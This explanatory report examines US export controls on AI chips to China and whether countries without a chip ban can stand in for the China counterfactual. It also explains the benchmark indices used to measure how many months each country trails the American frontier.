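# Countries that trail the United States in AI without a chip ban, as a comparison for China

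## The chip controls and the comparison with other countries

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has revised these export controls often, but they still rest on the idea that a country short of the best chips will struggle to build and run the best AI models. Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states never faced a comparable ban, yet their best models trail the American ones and mostly trail the Chinese ones too. This pattern has become part of the debate over whether the controls work, because it seems to show how much chips matter to countries that are free to buy them.

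### Why AI takes so many chips

A large language model uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters, to turn input text into output text. In training, computers feed trillions of words through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next word, and repeatedly adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the parameters but repeats much of the same arithmetic for every word of every answer. Most of that arithmetic can be done in parallel, so developers use chips that perform thousands of operations at once, usually descendants of the graphics processors (GPUs) in gaming computers. The processing capacity used to train and run models is called "compute."

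A single chip has too little memory to hold a leading model and would take longer than a human lifetime to train one, so developers link tens of thousands of them. The cluster's performance depends on each chip's speed, its memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and processor) and its interconnect (how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips). American officials have set limits on each of these at different times.

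The compute used for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, doubling about every six months, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The frontier here means the most capable models in existence at a given date. As it advances, a country whose models stop improving falls behind. A country's capability gap is the distance from its best model to the frontier, measured in points on a test index or in months.

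Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, estimates that Nvidia accounts for roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of installed computing capacity. China's main alternative is Huawei, which relies on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer whose most advanced workable process is about as fine as the one used for Nvidia's best chip of 2020. Nvidia's chief executive put its 2025 output at four to five million AI chips, while estimates for Huawei ran from 200,000 to 400,000. McGuire calculates that the best American chips were also about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. McGuire wants the controls kept, but this comparison draws on the two companies' published roadmaps.

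Other figures look more favourable to China. *Where Are They Now*, from the newsletter Eye on China, reports that the country's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10 per cent in 2020 to 41 per cent in 2025. Both accounts can be right, since a domestic supplier can win a large share of a market that the controls have kept small.

The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba with its Qwen series, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most American frontier models are available only as a service on their developers' terms. Other countries build on the Chinese models to avoid the cost of training one from scratch. The United Arab Emirates' K2-Think builds on Qwen, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, and so does Singapore's national model.

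### The controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. The October 2022 rules barred the export to China of any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. They also covered some computer systems containing such chips and the equipment for making the chips, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The equipment rules explain why SMIC has not advanced. Another rule bars Chinese designers from ordering advanced AI chips from foreign factories, though according to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside finished chips) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

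In the chapters below, "chip denial" means a ban of this kind or a cap tight enough to work like one. It does not include the milder case where a licence is required but officials usually grant it.

The 2022 rule covered chips with an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia almost immediately made slower versions of the A100 and its successor, the H100, so it could keep selling to China. The A800 ran at 400 gigabytes per second and the H800 at 300, and little else about the chips needed to change. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls this legal circumvention. BIS added both chips to the controlled list in 2023. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if any company redesigned a chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

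Nvidia reduced the performance of its next chip for China, the H20, far more. The H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of the chip it is based on, the H200, which is newer and better than the H100. In December 2024 the US government also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and a shortage of it limited Huawei's output in 2025.

The second Trump administration loosened the controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. It relicensed the H20 and agreed with Nvidia that the government would take a share of the revenue. According to Asia Society, supporters of the change argued that the chips were a generation or more out of date and that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software than to push them towards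 Huawei. On 8 December 2025 the administration said it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. From January 2026 BIS considered applications case by case, and it approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The United States charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country on their way to China.

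Few H200 chips reached China because the Chinese government obstructed imports. In January 2026 it instructed agents to block them, and officials told companies not to buy the chips unless they had to. Brookings reports that Chinese companies had bought none by mid-May, and quotes Trump as saying this was "because they chose not to." The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, still had to stay outside the mainland.

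Observers disagree about why China's government would turn away better chips than its own industry can make. Graylin and Rosenwasser think it wanted to force demand towards Chinese suppliers. McGuire, writing about Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20, thought it was almost certainly bargaining for something better. That explanation fits less well now that the better chip has been on offer for a year. Chinese companies plainly want the hardware. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year before. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain under US controls, went for more than 20 million yuan.

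The same story reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. The larger figure may be too high, because Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China of the chip generation that includes the H200 in the quarter to 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sold, or the story's two unnamed sources overestimated the number.

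In November 2026 the American side began to tighten China's access to chips again. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters. Since the controls began, Chinese companies had been unable to own advanced American chips but could legally rent time on them in data centres abroad. BIS closed this gap two days after Kress's announcement with a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90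 days to obtain a licence.

The administration does not want further restrictions, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 21 November that none were necessary. But by 4 December, congressional leaders had settled on adding three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

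At the start of December 2026, Chinese developers cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips, can import its second-best only in the small numbers their own government allows, and are losing easy access to rented chips. They still buy weaker products in bulk. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of an Nvidia graphics card that complies with the rules. Because the Chinese government now causes part of the country's shortage of American chips, 2026 is an awkward year for comparing China with other countries.

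### Why other countries come into the argument

The argument over the controls intensified after DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts how this figure upset assumptions about what frontier AI costs. Within weeks, Brookings (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to do more with less. Kumar (2025), an engineering professor, argued that advanced chips merely make AI cheaper, so a country can succeed without them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources but argues that chips are no longer a "chokepoint", since better algorithms can substitute for hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, saying that the gap between the United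 States and China narrowed during three years of restrictions.

Defenders of the controls interpret the same years differently. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, leaving compute as the only American advantage. He notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to compute is its biggest constraint. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credits the restrictions with a commanding American lead in key parts of the competition, but expresses doubt that the effect will last.

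All of these writers are estimating, mostly without saying so, what China would have achieved with free access to chips. Nobody can observe that counterfactual. Comparing China before and after the controls began in October 2022 helps little, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month and the boom that followed changed spending and research everywhere. The gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show how much the controls mattered either. If the gap shrank from a year to six months under the controls, it might have closed completely without them, or it might have shrunk by the same amount.

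No one can observe how China's AI would have developed without the chip controls, but perhaps countries that the ban left alone can stand in for China. The usual candidates are Europe (the EU and the United Kingdom), Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. All have money and an interest in building their own AI, and none was denied chips, although some American licensing rules did apply to them.

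Europe is the most common comparison for China. Naked Capitalism's *What Can Europe Learn From China’s Critical-Tech Innovation Push?* (2025) uses patents to measure how quickly each region reproduces new technology from elsewhere. By this measure, European innovators take more than twice as long as Chinese or American ones to replicate foreign breakthroughs in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, and the Chinese are nearly as quick as the Americans even in fields under strict export controls. Patents are a rough guide to who can train a frontier model, but people draw the same contrast from the models themselves. In *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, Dubach presents the French company Mistral as Europe's main exception and DeepSeek as proof that China could build under sanctions.

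From comparisons like these, people draw two inferences:

- Countries with free access to advanced chips also lag behind the United States, so access to chips matters little.
- China outperforms those countries despite the ban, so the ban is weak.

The claim that chips matter to AI progress is separate from the claim that the ban keeps China from using them. Chips might matter a great deal while smuggling and rented compute undermine the ban, or the ban might have no loopholes but make little difference because chips are unimportant.

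Both inferences also depend on why the comparison countries lag, and there are four main explanations other than access to chips. Capital is the money that developers can raise and spend on chips, data centres and salaries before they have any revenue. Talent is the supply of researchers and engineers able to build frontier models, counted by where they work rather than where they grew up. The ecosystem includes cloud companies, suppliers, other AI companies that a developer can learn from and hire from, and the rules they all operate under. Market size is the number of customers a developer can readily reach and how much they will pay, which limits how much training spending it can hope to earn back. Graylin and Rosenwasser, for instance, blame over-regulation for Europe's shortage of frontier companies and say limited venture capital makes it worse, so their explanation combines ecosystem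 and capital.

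## What makes a country a fair comparison for China

The effect of the export controls on Chinese AI is the difference between how capable China's best models are and how capable they would be if the United States had never imposed the controls:

*effect = China's score with the controls − China's score without the controls*

The effect of the chip controls is China's score on any test of AI capability minus the score it would have had without the controls, so a negative effect means that the controls held China back. Testers can measure only the first score, and people who use Europe or Japan as a comparison are trying to estimate the second.

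Suppose that China's best model scores 80 on some index and Europe's best scores 60. If China would have reached 95 with free access to chips, the controls cost it 15 points. If it would have reached 80 anyway, they cost it nothing. If it would have reached only 75, because the shortage pushed its engineers to become more efficient, the controls raised its score by 5. Europe scores 60 in every case, because the 20 points between China and Europe have two parts:

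*China's lead over Europe = effect of the controls + the lead China would have had without them*

In the three cases the sum is −15 + 35, 0 + 20 and 5 + 15, so the 20-point lead alone doesn't show which case is correct. Using Europe's 60 as China's score without controls would imply that the controls raised China's score by 20 points, or a third. Hardly anyone who cites Europe believes that. They must have a higher score in mind, and their argument depends on where they got it.

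"With the controls" also needs a date and a level of enforcement. American officials denied China licences by default until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips, so a Chinese model trained in 2024 and one trained in late 2026 were trained under different policies. Leaks also affected both. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that a licence is required for sales of high-end chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls, takes this to mean that American firms had been making such sales illicitly. The guidance could also mean only that sellers had misread the rules, but either way the chips had reached Chinese companies. China's actual score therefore shows how it performed under the controls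 as the government enforced them, and stricter enforcement might have had a larger effect.

Another country's score can stand in for the score China would have had without the controls if three things are true. The United States must not have restricted that country's access to AI technology. The country must resemble China in everything else that determines how good its models are. And the controls on China must not have changed that country's score.

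### American restrictions on the other countries

Buyers in Japan, South Korea, Britain and most of western Europe could order as many advanced chips as they could pay for throughout the period, but sales to the Gulf needed US permission. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the US government required it to get a licence before selling some A100s and H100s to certain customers, including some in the Middle East. After reports that the chips were on a "no-export" list, the Commerce Department said that the White House "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East," according to Al-Monitor (2023).

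In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to countries on any of three American lists, which cover national-security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes, unless the country was also on a list of close partners. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* gives the UAE as an example, and the rule also covered Saudi Arabia. Officials reviewed applications for most of these countries with a presumption of approval. They applied a presumption of denial to China and other countries under an arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in those countries, including their subsidiaries in places such as Dubai.

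Licensing can delay chip shipments even when approval is presumed. Lennart Heim of RAND explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, that each shipment to the UAE had needed its own licence. Microsoft would need one to equip a data centre there, and imports by the Emirati company G42 from the American chipmaker Cerebras would need another. The partnership between Microsoft and G42 took months to negotiate. American officials had some reason to be slow. In October 2023 DW's *US-China 'tech war'* reported that KAUST, a Saudi university with many Chinese students and teachers, was due to receive 3,000 H100s, and that chips in the region might leak to China.

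The licences may have slowed the Gulf's data centres in 2024, and the delay mattered more there than it would have in a country that couldn't afford large orders. But they can't explain why the Gulf had no frontier developer before the licences were required. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, chips that a Gulf buyer could also have ordered at the time, and released it in March 2023, five months before Nvidia's disclosure. The Gulf states are therefore a comparison without chip restrictions up to the summer of 2023, and one with light restrictions since then.

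The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far more ambitious. It divided the world into three tiers, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The United States' 18 closest partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, were in the first tier and could buy unlimited chips. China and other arms-embargoed countries were in the third and could buy none. Most of the world was in the second, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal.

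A country in the middle tier could import chips with the combined processing power of 49,901 Nvidia H100s through the end of 2027. CSIS estimated that the full allowance would cost about $1.25 billion and provide more than double the compute behind GPT-4. Newer chips are more powerful, so the allowance would have covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 13,000 of the still newer GB300s. A company that met strict security conditions could apply for more, up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. According to CSIS, the aim was to keep these countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

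If officials had enforced the cap, it would in effect have denied chips to any middle-tier country trying to train frontier models. It would hardly have affected a country that had never planned to buy 50,000 advanced chips. Some Gulf buyers would have gained at first, because they had needed a licence for every purchase and the new rule let small buyers import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents by notifying BIS.

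Nobody had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule before 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the new administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule, and told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, although most accounts give this as the date of repeal. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a year later the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found the rule still in the federal code and legally in effect. BIS removed most of it only on 19 November 2026, in the same regulation that restricted remote access to chips. By then the rule had existed for 22 months, and its caps had never taken effect.

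A threatened cap can still discourage investment. Someone planning a large data centre in Warsaw had reason to wait between January and May 2025, and exporters faced some legal doubt afterwards. That might have delayed a few projects by a few months, but it cannot explain why Poland was already behind the United States when the rule appeared in January 2025. France and Germany were never under the cap.

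Two later measures affect the comparison even less. The Commerce Department drafted a rule requiring American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The November 2026 regulation restored the older licence requirement for the lists that include the Gulf states. Morrison Foerster notes that it also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The regulation came less than three weeks before the start of December 2026, too late to have affected any model now in use.

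A developer denied access to someone else's finished model loses a tool, perhaps an important one for writing code, but can still train its own. Without chips, it cannot train a large model. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of model parameters as well as chips, but it exempted models trained with 10^26 or fewer arithmetic operations and any model whose parameters were public.

The United States briefly restricted foreign access to finished models in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the government ordered the company to stop giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government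 seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 at the same time, while access for foreign partners was still under discussion. Americans, Europeans and Japanese had all lost access for nearly three weeks to two models that had been out for three days. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and a restriction this short cannot explain a lag that goes back years.

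The loss of access may matter more for what other countries do next. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and argue that a country relying on American models now has to plan for losing them. If governments respond by funding their own models, a restriction on American technology could raise the comparison countries' scores. Any such increase would come after 2026, and researchers would have to allow for it before using later scores.

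### Finding a country like China

The United States restricted chip exports to China because China was a strong rival. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would further "its goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States." Officials would have had much less reason to restrict a country with little chance of building such models, so their decision depended partly on how well they expected China to do in AI.

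The same problem arises in medicine. If doctors give a drug only to their sickest patients, those patients may die more often than the rest even though the drug helps, so a simple comparison makes the drug look harmful. The United States put chip controls on the rival with the best prospects, which would probably have beaten the others anyway, so a simple comparison makes the controls look weaker than they are.

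Like China, Russia, Iran and North Korea face a near-total ban on advanced chips, but none of the three is a leading AI power. Most of the difference in AI between Russia and France, or between China and France, comes from what the countries were like before the ban. Someone who ignored this could conclude from the first comparison that chip bans are devastating and from the second that they do nothing.

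When no single country is a close enough match, economists often build a comparison out of several. This method, called synthetic control, takes a weighted average of places that did not receive the policy. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. No other Spanish region resembled it closely enough, but a blend of about 85 per cent Catalonia and 15 per cent Madrid did, so they used that blend to estimate how the Basque economy would have performed without terrorism.

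For China, a researcher would choose weights for the untreated countries so that their average matched China before October 2022 on whatever predicts AI capability, such as the size of the market and the number of skilled researchers. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to one. The missing score is then

*China's score without the controls ≈ w₁ × (score of country 1) + w₂ × (score of country 2) + …*

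The weights must add up to one because the method is meant to describe a country somewhere between the real ones, so the average on any measure can't exceed the highest value among the countries in it. The invented figures below set China at 100 for both market size and talent.

| Country | Market | Talent |
|---|---|---|
| China | 100 | 100 |
| Germany | 25 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 25 |
| Japan | 25 | 10 |
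| South Korea | 10 | 10 |
| UAE | 5 | 5 |
| United States | 150 | 150 |

On a scale where China is 100, an equal mix of Germany and the United Kingdom has a market of 22.5 and talent of 20. Changing the weights, or adding Japan, South Korea and the UAE, cannot raise either figure above 25, a quarter of China's level. The AI capability of any such mix is therefore weak evidence of what China would have done with more chips.

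Adding four Germanys together would reach 100 on market size, but that would be a sum rather than an average, and it would assume that four countries with separate companies and governments would do what one country four times as large would do. The same problem arises with Europe. Its combined economy is at least as large as China's, so a researcher who counted it as one country could match China on output. But a European developer still has to sell across more than two dozen legal systems and almost as many languages, so the total overstates the market it can easily reach.

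With the United States in the pool, a blend of countries can closely match China. A blend of 60 per cent United States and 40 per cent Germany has a market of 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 25 = 100 and talent of 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 15 = 96, almost exactly the same as China's. If the best American model scores 100 on the capability index and the best German one scores 50, the blend scores 80. China's actual score in the earlier example was also 80, so the estimated effect of the controls would be zero.

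That estimate of zero is unreliable because it assumes that AI capability rises in a straight line with size, so that a country 60 per cent of the way from Germany to the United States in size ends up 60 per cent of the way between their scores. But training a frontier model costs roughly the same everywhere, so capability depends on whether a country has a company that can pay for it. A market two thirds the size of America's might well be enough to support one. In that case, China could have scored 95 instead of 80 without the controls, and the same data would mean that the controls had lowered its score by 15 points. The estimate would also give most of the weight to the United States, which wrote the controls and whose companies can buy chips that would otherwise have gone to China.

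The United States is more useful as an upper limit. If China would not have overtaken it even with free access to chips, China's score without the controls would be at most 100, so the controls cannot have lowered its score by more than 20 points. Europe can provide a lower limit only if one is sure that the controls did not help China, and in that case China's own score of 80 is already a better one.

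Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. Matching countries on current compute could hide the effect of the controls, which are supposed to work by reducing China's compute. Suppose they cut it by half and a researcher then found a country without controls that had exactly as much as China has now. The two might produce equally good models, and the comparison would show no effect even if China would have led with the missing half. Researchers can only match on conditions from before October 2022, or on ones that the controls could not have changed.

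Conditions before October 2022 are not much help either. A comparison that blends several countries is convincing when the blend tracked the real country for years before the policy began. The chip controls came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone was comparing countries by their best chatbot, so there is almost no earlier record against which to check a blend. Difference-in-differences, which compares how much each country changed over the same period, doesn't require matching China's size, but it also needs an earlier record to check the comparison.

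### Effects of the controls outside China

The controls also must not have changed the comparison country's results. Europe might have had to pay more for chips if Chinese companies had been bidding for them too. If so, the controls raised Europe's score. Using that score to estimate how China would have done without the controls would then give too high an estimate and overstate how much the controls harmed China.

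Nvidia's sales suggest how large the effect could be. In November 2023 it told investors that China and the other places under the new rules had accounted for about a quarter of its data-centre revenue. Fortune (2023) reports that the company expected sales there to fall sharply, but expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for it. If Nvidia had sold nothing more to these places and redirected every chip, its remaining customers would have received a third more than before, since their share would have risen from 75 to 100 per cent. The true figure must be lower, because Nvidia went on selling weaker chips to China and some of the growth elsewhere would have happened anyway.

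Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis gave another reason to doubt that every chip found a new buyer. Patel said on ChinaTalk that many could not have gone to Western companies because the West did not have enough data centres for them. Chinese demand had also encouraged suppliers to expand, so losing it could reduce the total number of chips they made. Any redirected chips probably went mostly to American companies. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data from early 2025, estimates that the United States has more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Extra chips there help advance the frontier, so Europe can fall further behind it without becoming any worse at AI.

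Chinese companies also rented data-centre capacity abroad. CSIS expected Malaysia's capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, with ByteDance alone leasing 628. Some of that growth would have come without the controls, because Malaysia was also attracting American cloud companies, but some came because Chinese companies could rent chips there that they could not import. The controls on China therefore helped build Malaysia's AI industry, which would make Malaysia a poor comparison even though it faced no chip ban in these years.

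Chinese open-weight models create a different problem. The scores of models built on Qwen, such as the UAE's K2-Think, partly measure Chinese training. If the controls made Qwen worse, they made K2-Think worse too, and comparing China with the UAE would understate the damage. For example, if a chip shortage lowered Qwen's score by ten points, and that lowered K2-Think's by eight, the gap between them would change by only two points.

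The controls may also have made Chinese models easier to get. A company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide has a reason to publish its model and let others run it, although Chinese developers have other reasons to do this, including winning users from American rivals. If the controls encouraged open releases, they raised scores in every country that builds on those models, which would make the controls look more harmful to China than they were. It is hard to tell whether this effect or the damage to the models themselves is larger.

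Free models are now good enough to be a plausible alternative to training a national one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test by British and American government institutes in which models tried to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. The leading American models got through an average of 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 through 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3 was well behind on this task, but Woodward and Rogoyski still recommend open-weight models to countries without their own, as a hedge against losing access to American ones. A government that follows this advice has less reason to pay for training from scratch, so its national model may be a poor guide to what its engineers could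 do.

Japan and the Netherlands also take part in the controls on China. Since 2023 both governments have required export licences for some advanced chipmaking machines, which their companies make and Chinese factories need. These licences account for part of the controls' effect on China, and Dutch and Japanese toolmakers lose some sales because of them. This is a small problem for a comparison of AI models, because the toolmakers do not train any, but it would be a serious one for a comparison of chip industries.

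### The small number of countries

Even a country that met every condition would be only one case. To judge whether a synthetic-control result could be luck, researchers usually repeat the calculation for each untreated country as if it had received the policy. If the treated country's result stands out from the others, the policy probably had an effect. With the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, the UAE and Saudi Arabia as the comparison, China would be one of seven. Even if the policy had no effect, China's result would be the most extreme one time in seven, or about 14 per cent of the time. Reaching the usual standard of 5 per cent would take at least 19 comparison countries.

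Counting the EU's members separately would give the table enough rows but add little information, because the members share many of the same rules and most have no company that trains large models. Twenty countries without a frontier developer are no more useful than one for estimating what China would have done without the chip ban.

The countries that have a developer often depend on a single company. Europe's best score is usually Mistral's. Three researchers founded Mistral in 2023 after leaving Google DeepMind and Meta. If they had stayed, Europe would probably look much further behind, even with the same access to chips.

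## How far each country trails the American frontier

Most estimates of how far a country trails in AI use either the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, or the Intelligence Index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Both combine many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single number, but in different ways, and only Epoch's number converts easily into months of lag.

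### How the indices combine benchmarks

Developers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, so a plain average would favour models that happened to take easy ones. Epoch gets around this with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The method gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores on it rise as models improve:

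*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right. If the slope is 0.1 (an invented figure), a model 10 points more capable should get 73 per cent, and one 10 points less capable should get 27 per cent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach in full. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

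A model's score can change as new results come in. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in Epoch's May 2026 data and 152.6 in the September data. But Epoch recalculates all the scores together, so scores from the same batch of data are comparable even when the models came out years apart.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version of the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth a quarter of the total. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of model designs lists Mistral Large 4, the newest model from the French company Mistral, at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. These scores average 26, the model's published total.

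An average like this depends on which tests are in it. When leading models do well on a test, it no longer separates them, so Artificial Analysis replaces it with a harder one and every model's score falls. The company used nine versions of the index during 2026.

| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (version 4.1, July) | 50 (version 4.3, September) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 (version 4.1, July) | 47 (version 4.3, September) |
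| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (version 4.1.1, August) | 51 (version 4.3, September) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 38 (version 4.3.2, October) | 26 (version 5.0, November) |

None of these models got worse. Mistral's 26 from November is 31 points below the 57 that China's Kimi K3 scored in July, but most of that gap is probably due to the change of tests. The blogger datamager accepts that the resets are deliberate but argues that the same results could support a continuous measure. According to its *AI Trends*, Artificial Analysis now publishes one, a Progress Index that uses item response theory, as Epoch does, and has a chart by country.

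### From points to months

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without this ability had advanced by 6 points a year. A gap in points therefore converts to months as follows:

*lag in months = gap in points ÷ points gained per year × 12*

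At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points equals about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). At the older rate of 6 points a year, it equals 16 months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January, and put the lag at four months rather than seven. Most of the difference between the two lags comes from how Epoch decides when one model has caught up with another. It recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of them, which favours the trailing model. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

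The remaining month comes from the frontier moving faster than its long-run average. It gained 11.7 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a rate of 16.5 a year, at which 8 points take just under six months. The same gap can therefore be four, six or seven months depending on the rule used, and a lag quoted without its rule could be off by three months either way.

Epoch thinks its figure probably understates the true lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models. Both problems affect China's scores, because nearly all its leading models are open-weight.

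### China

Epoch AI measured China's lag for each day since 2023 by finding the last time the leading American model had been no better than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in the spring of 2024, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

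Later data put China somewhat closer. In the scores Epoch collected on 1 September 2026, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 157.3 points, and the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, has 162.5. The 5.2-point gap corresponds to a lag of between four and five months. Release dates show a similar lag, since GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to beat Kimi K3's score, came out on 5 March, a little over four months before Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. The plausible ranges for the scores of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 just overlap.

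A country's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until the next release. By 1 September no Chinese developer had beaten Kimi K3, so the lag had reached six months, close to the long-run average.

Other observers thought that China had nearly caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks. It quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional belief that China lagged by six to eight months. DW described the gap as "just a few months."

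The most optimistic estimates rest on the Intelligence Index. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57, behind Claude Fable 5 on 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 59. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the first American model to beat it was Claude Fable 5, which was only five weeks older. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are ahead of Kimi K3 by 1.3 and 0.4 points. Differences this small are well within the margins of error, but how these models are ranked partly determines whether China's estimated lag is five weeks or four months.

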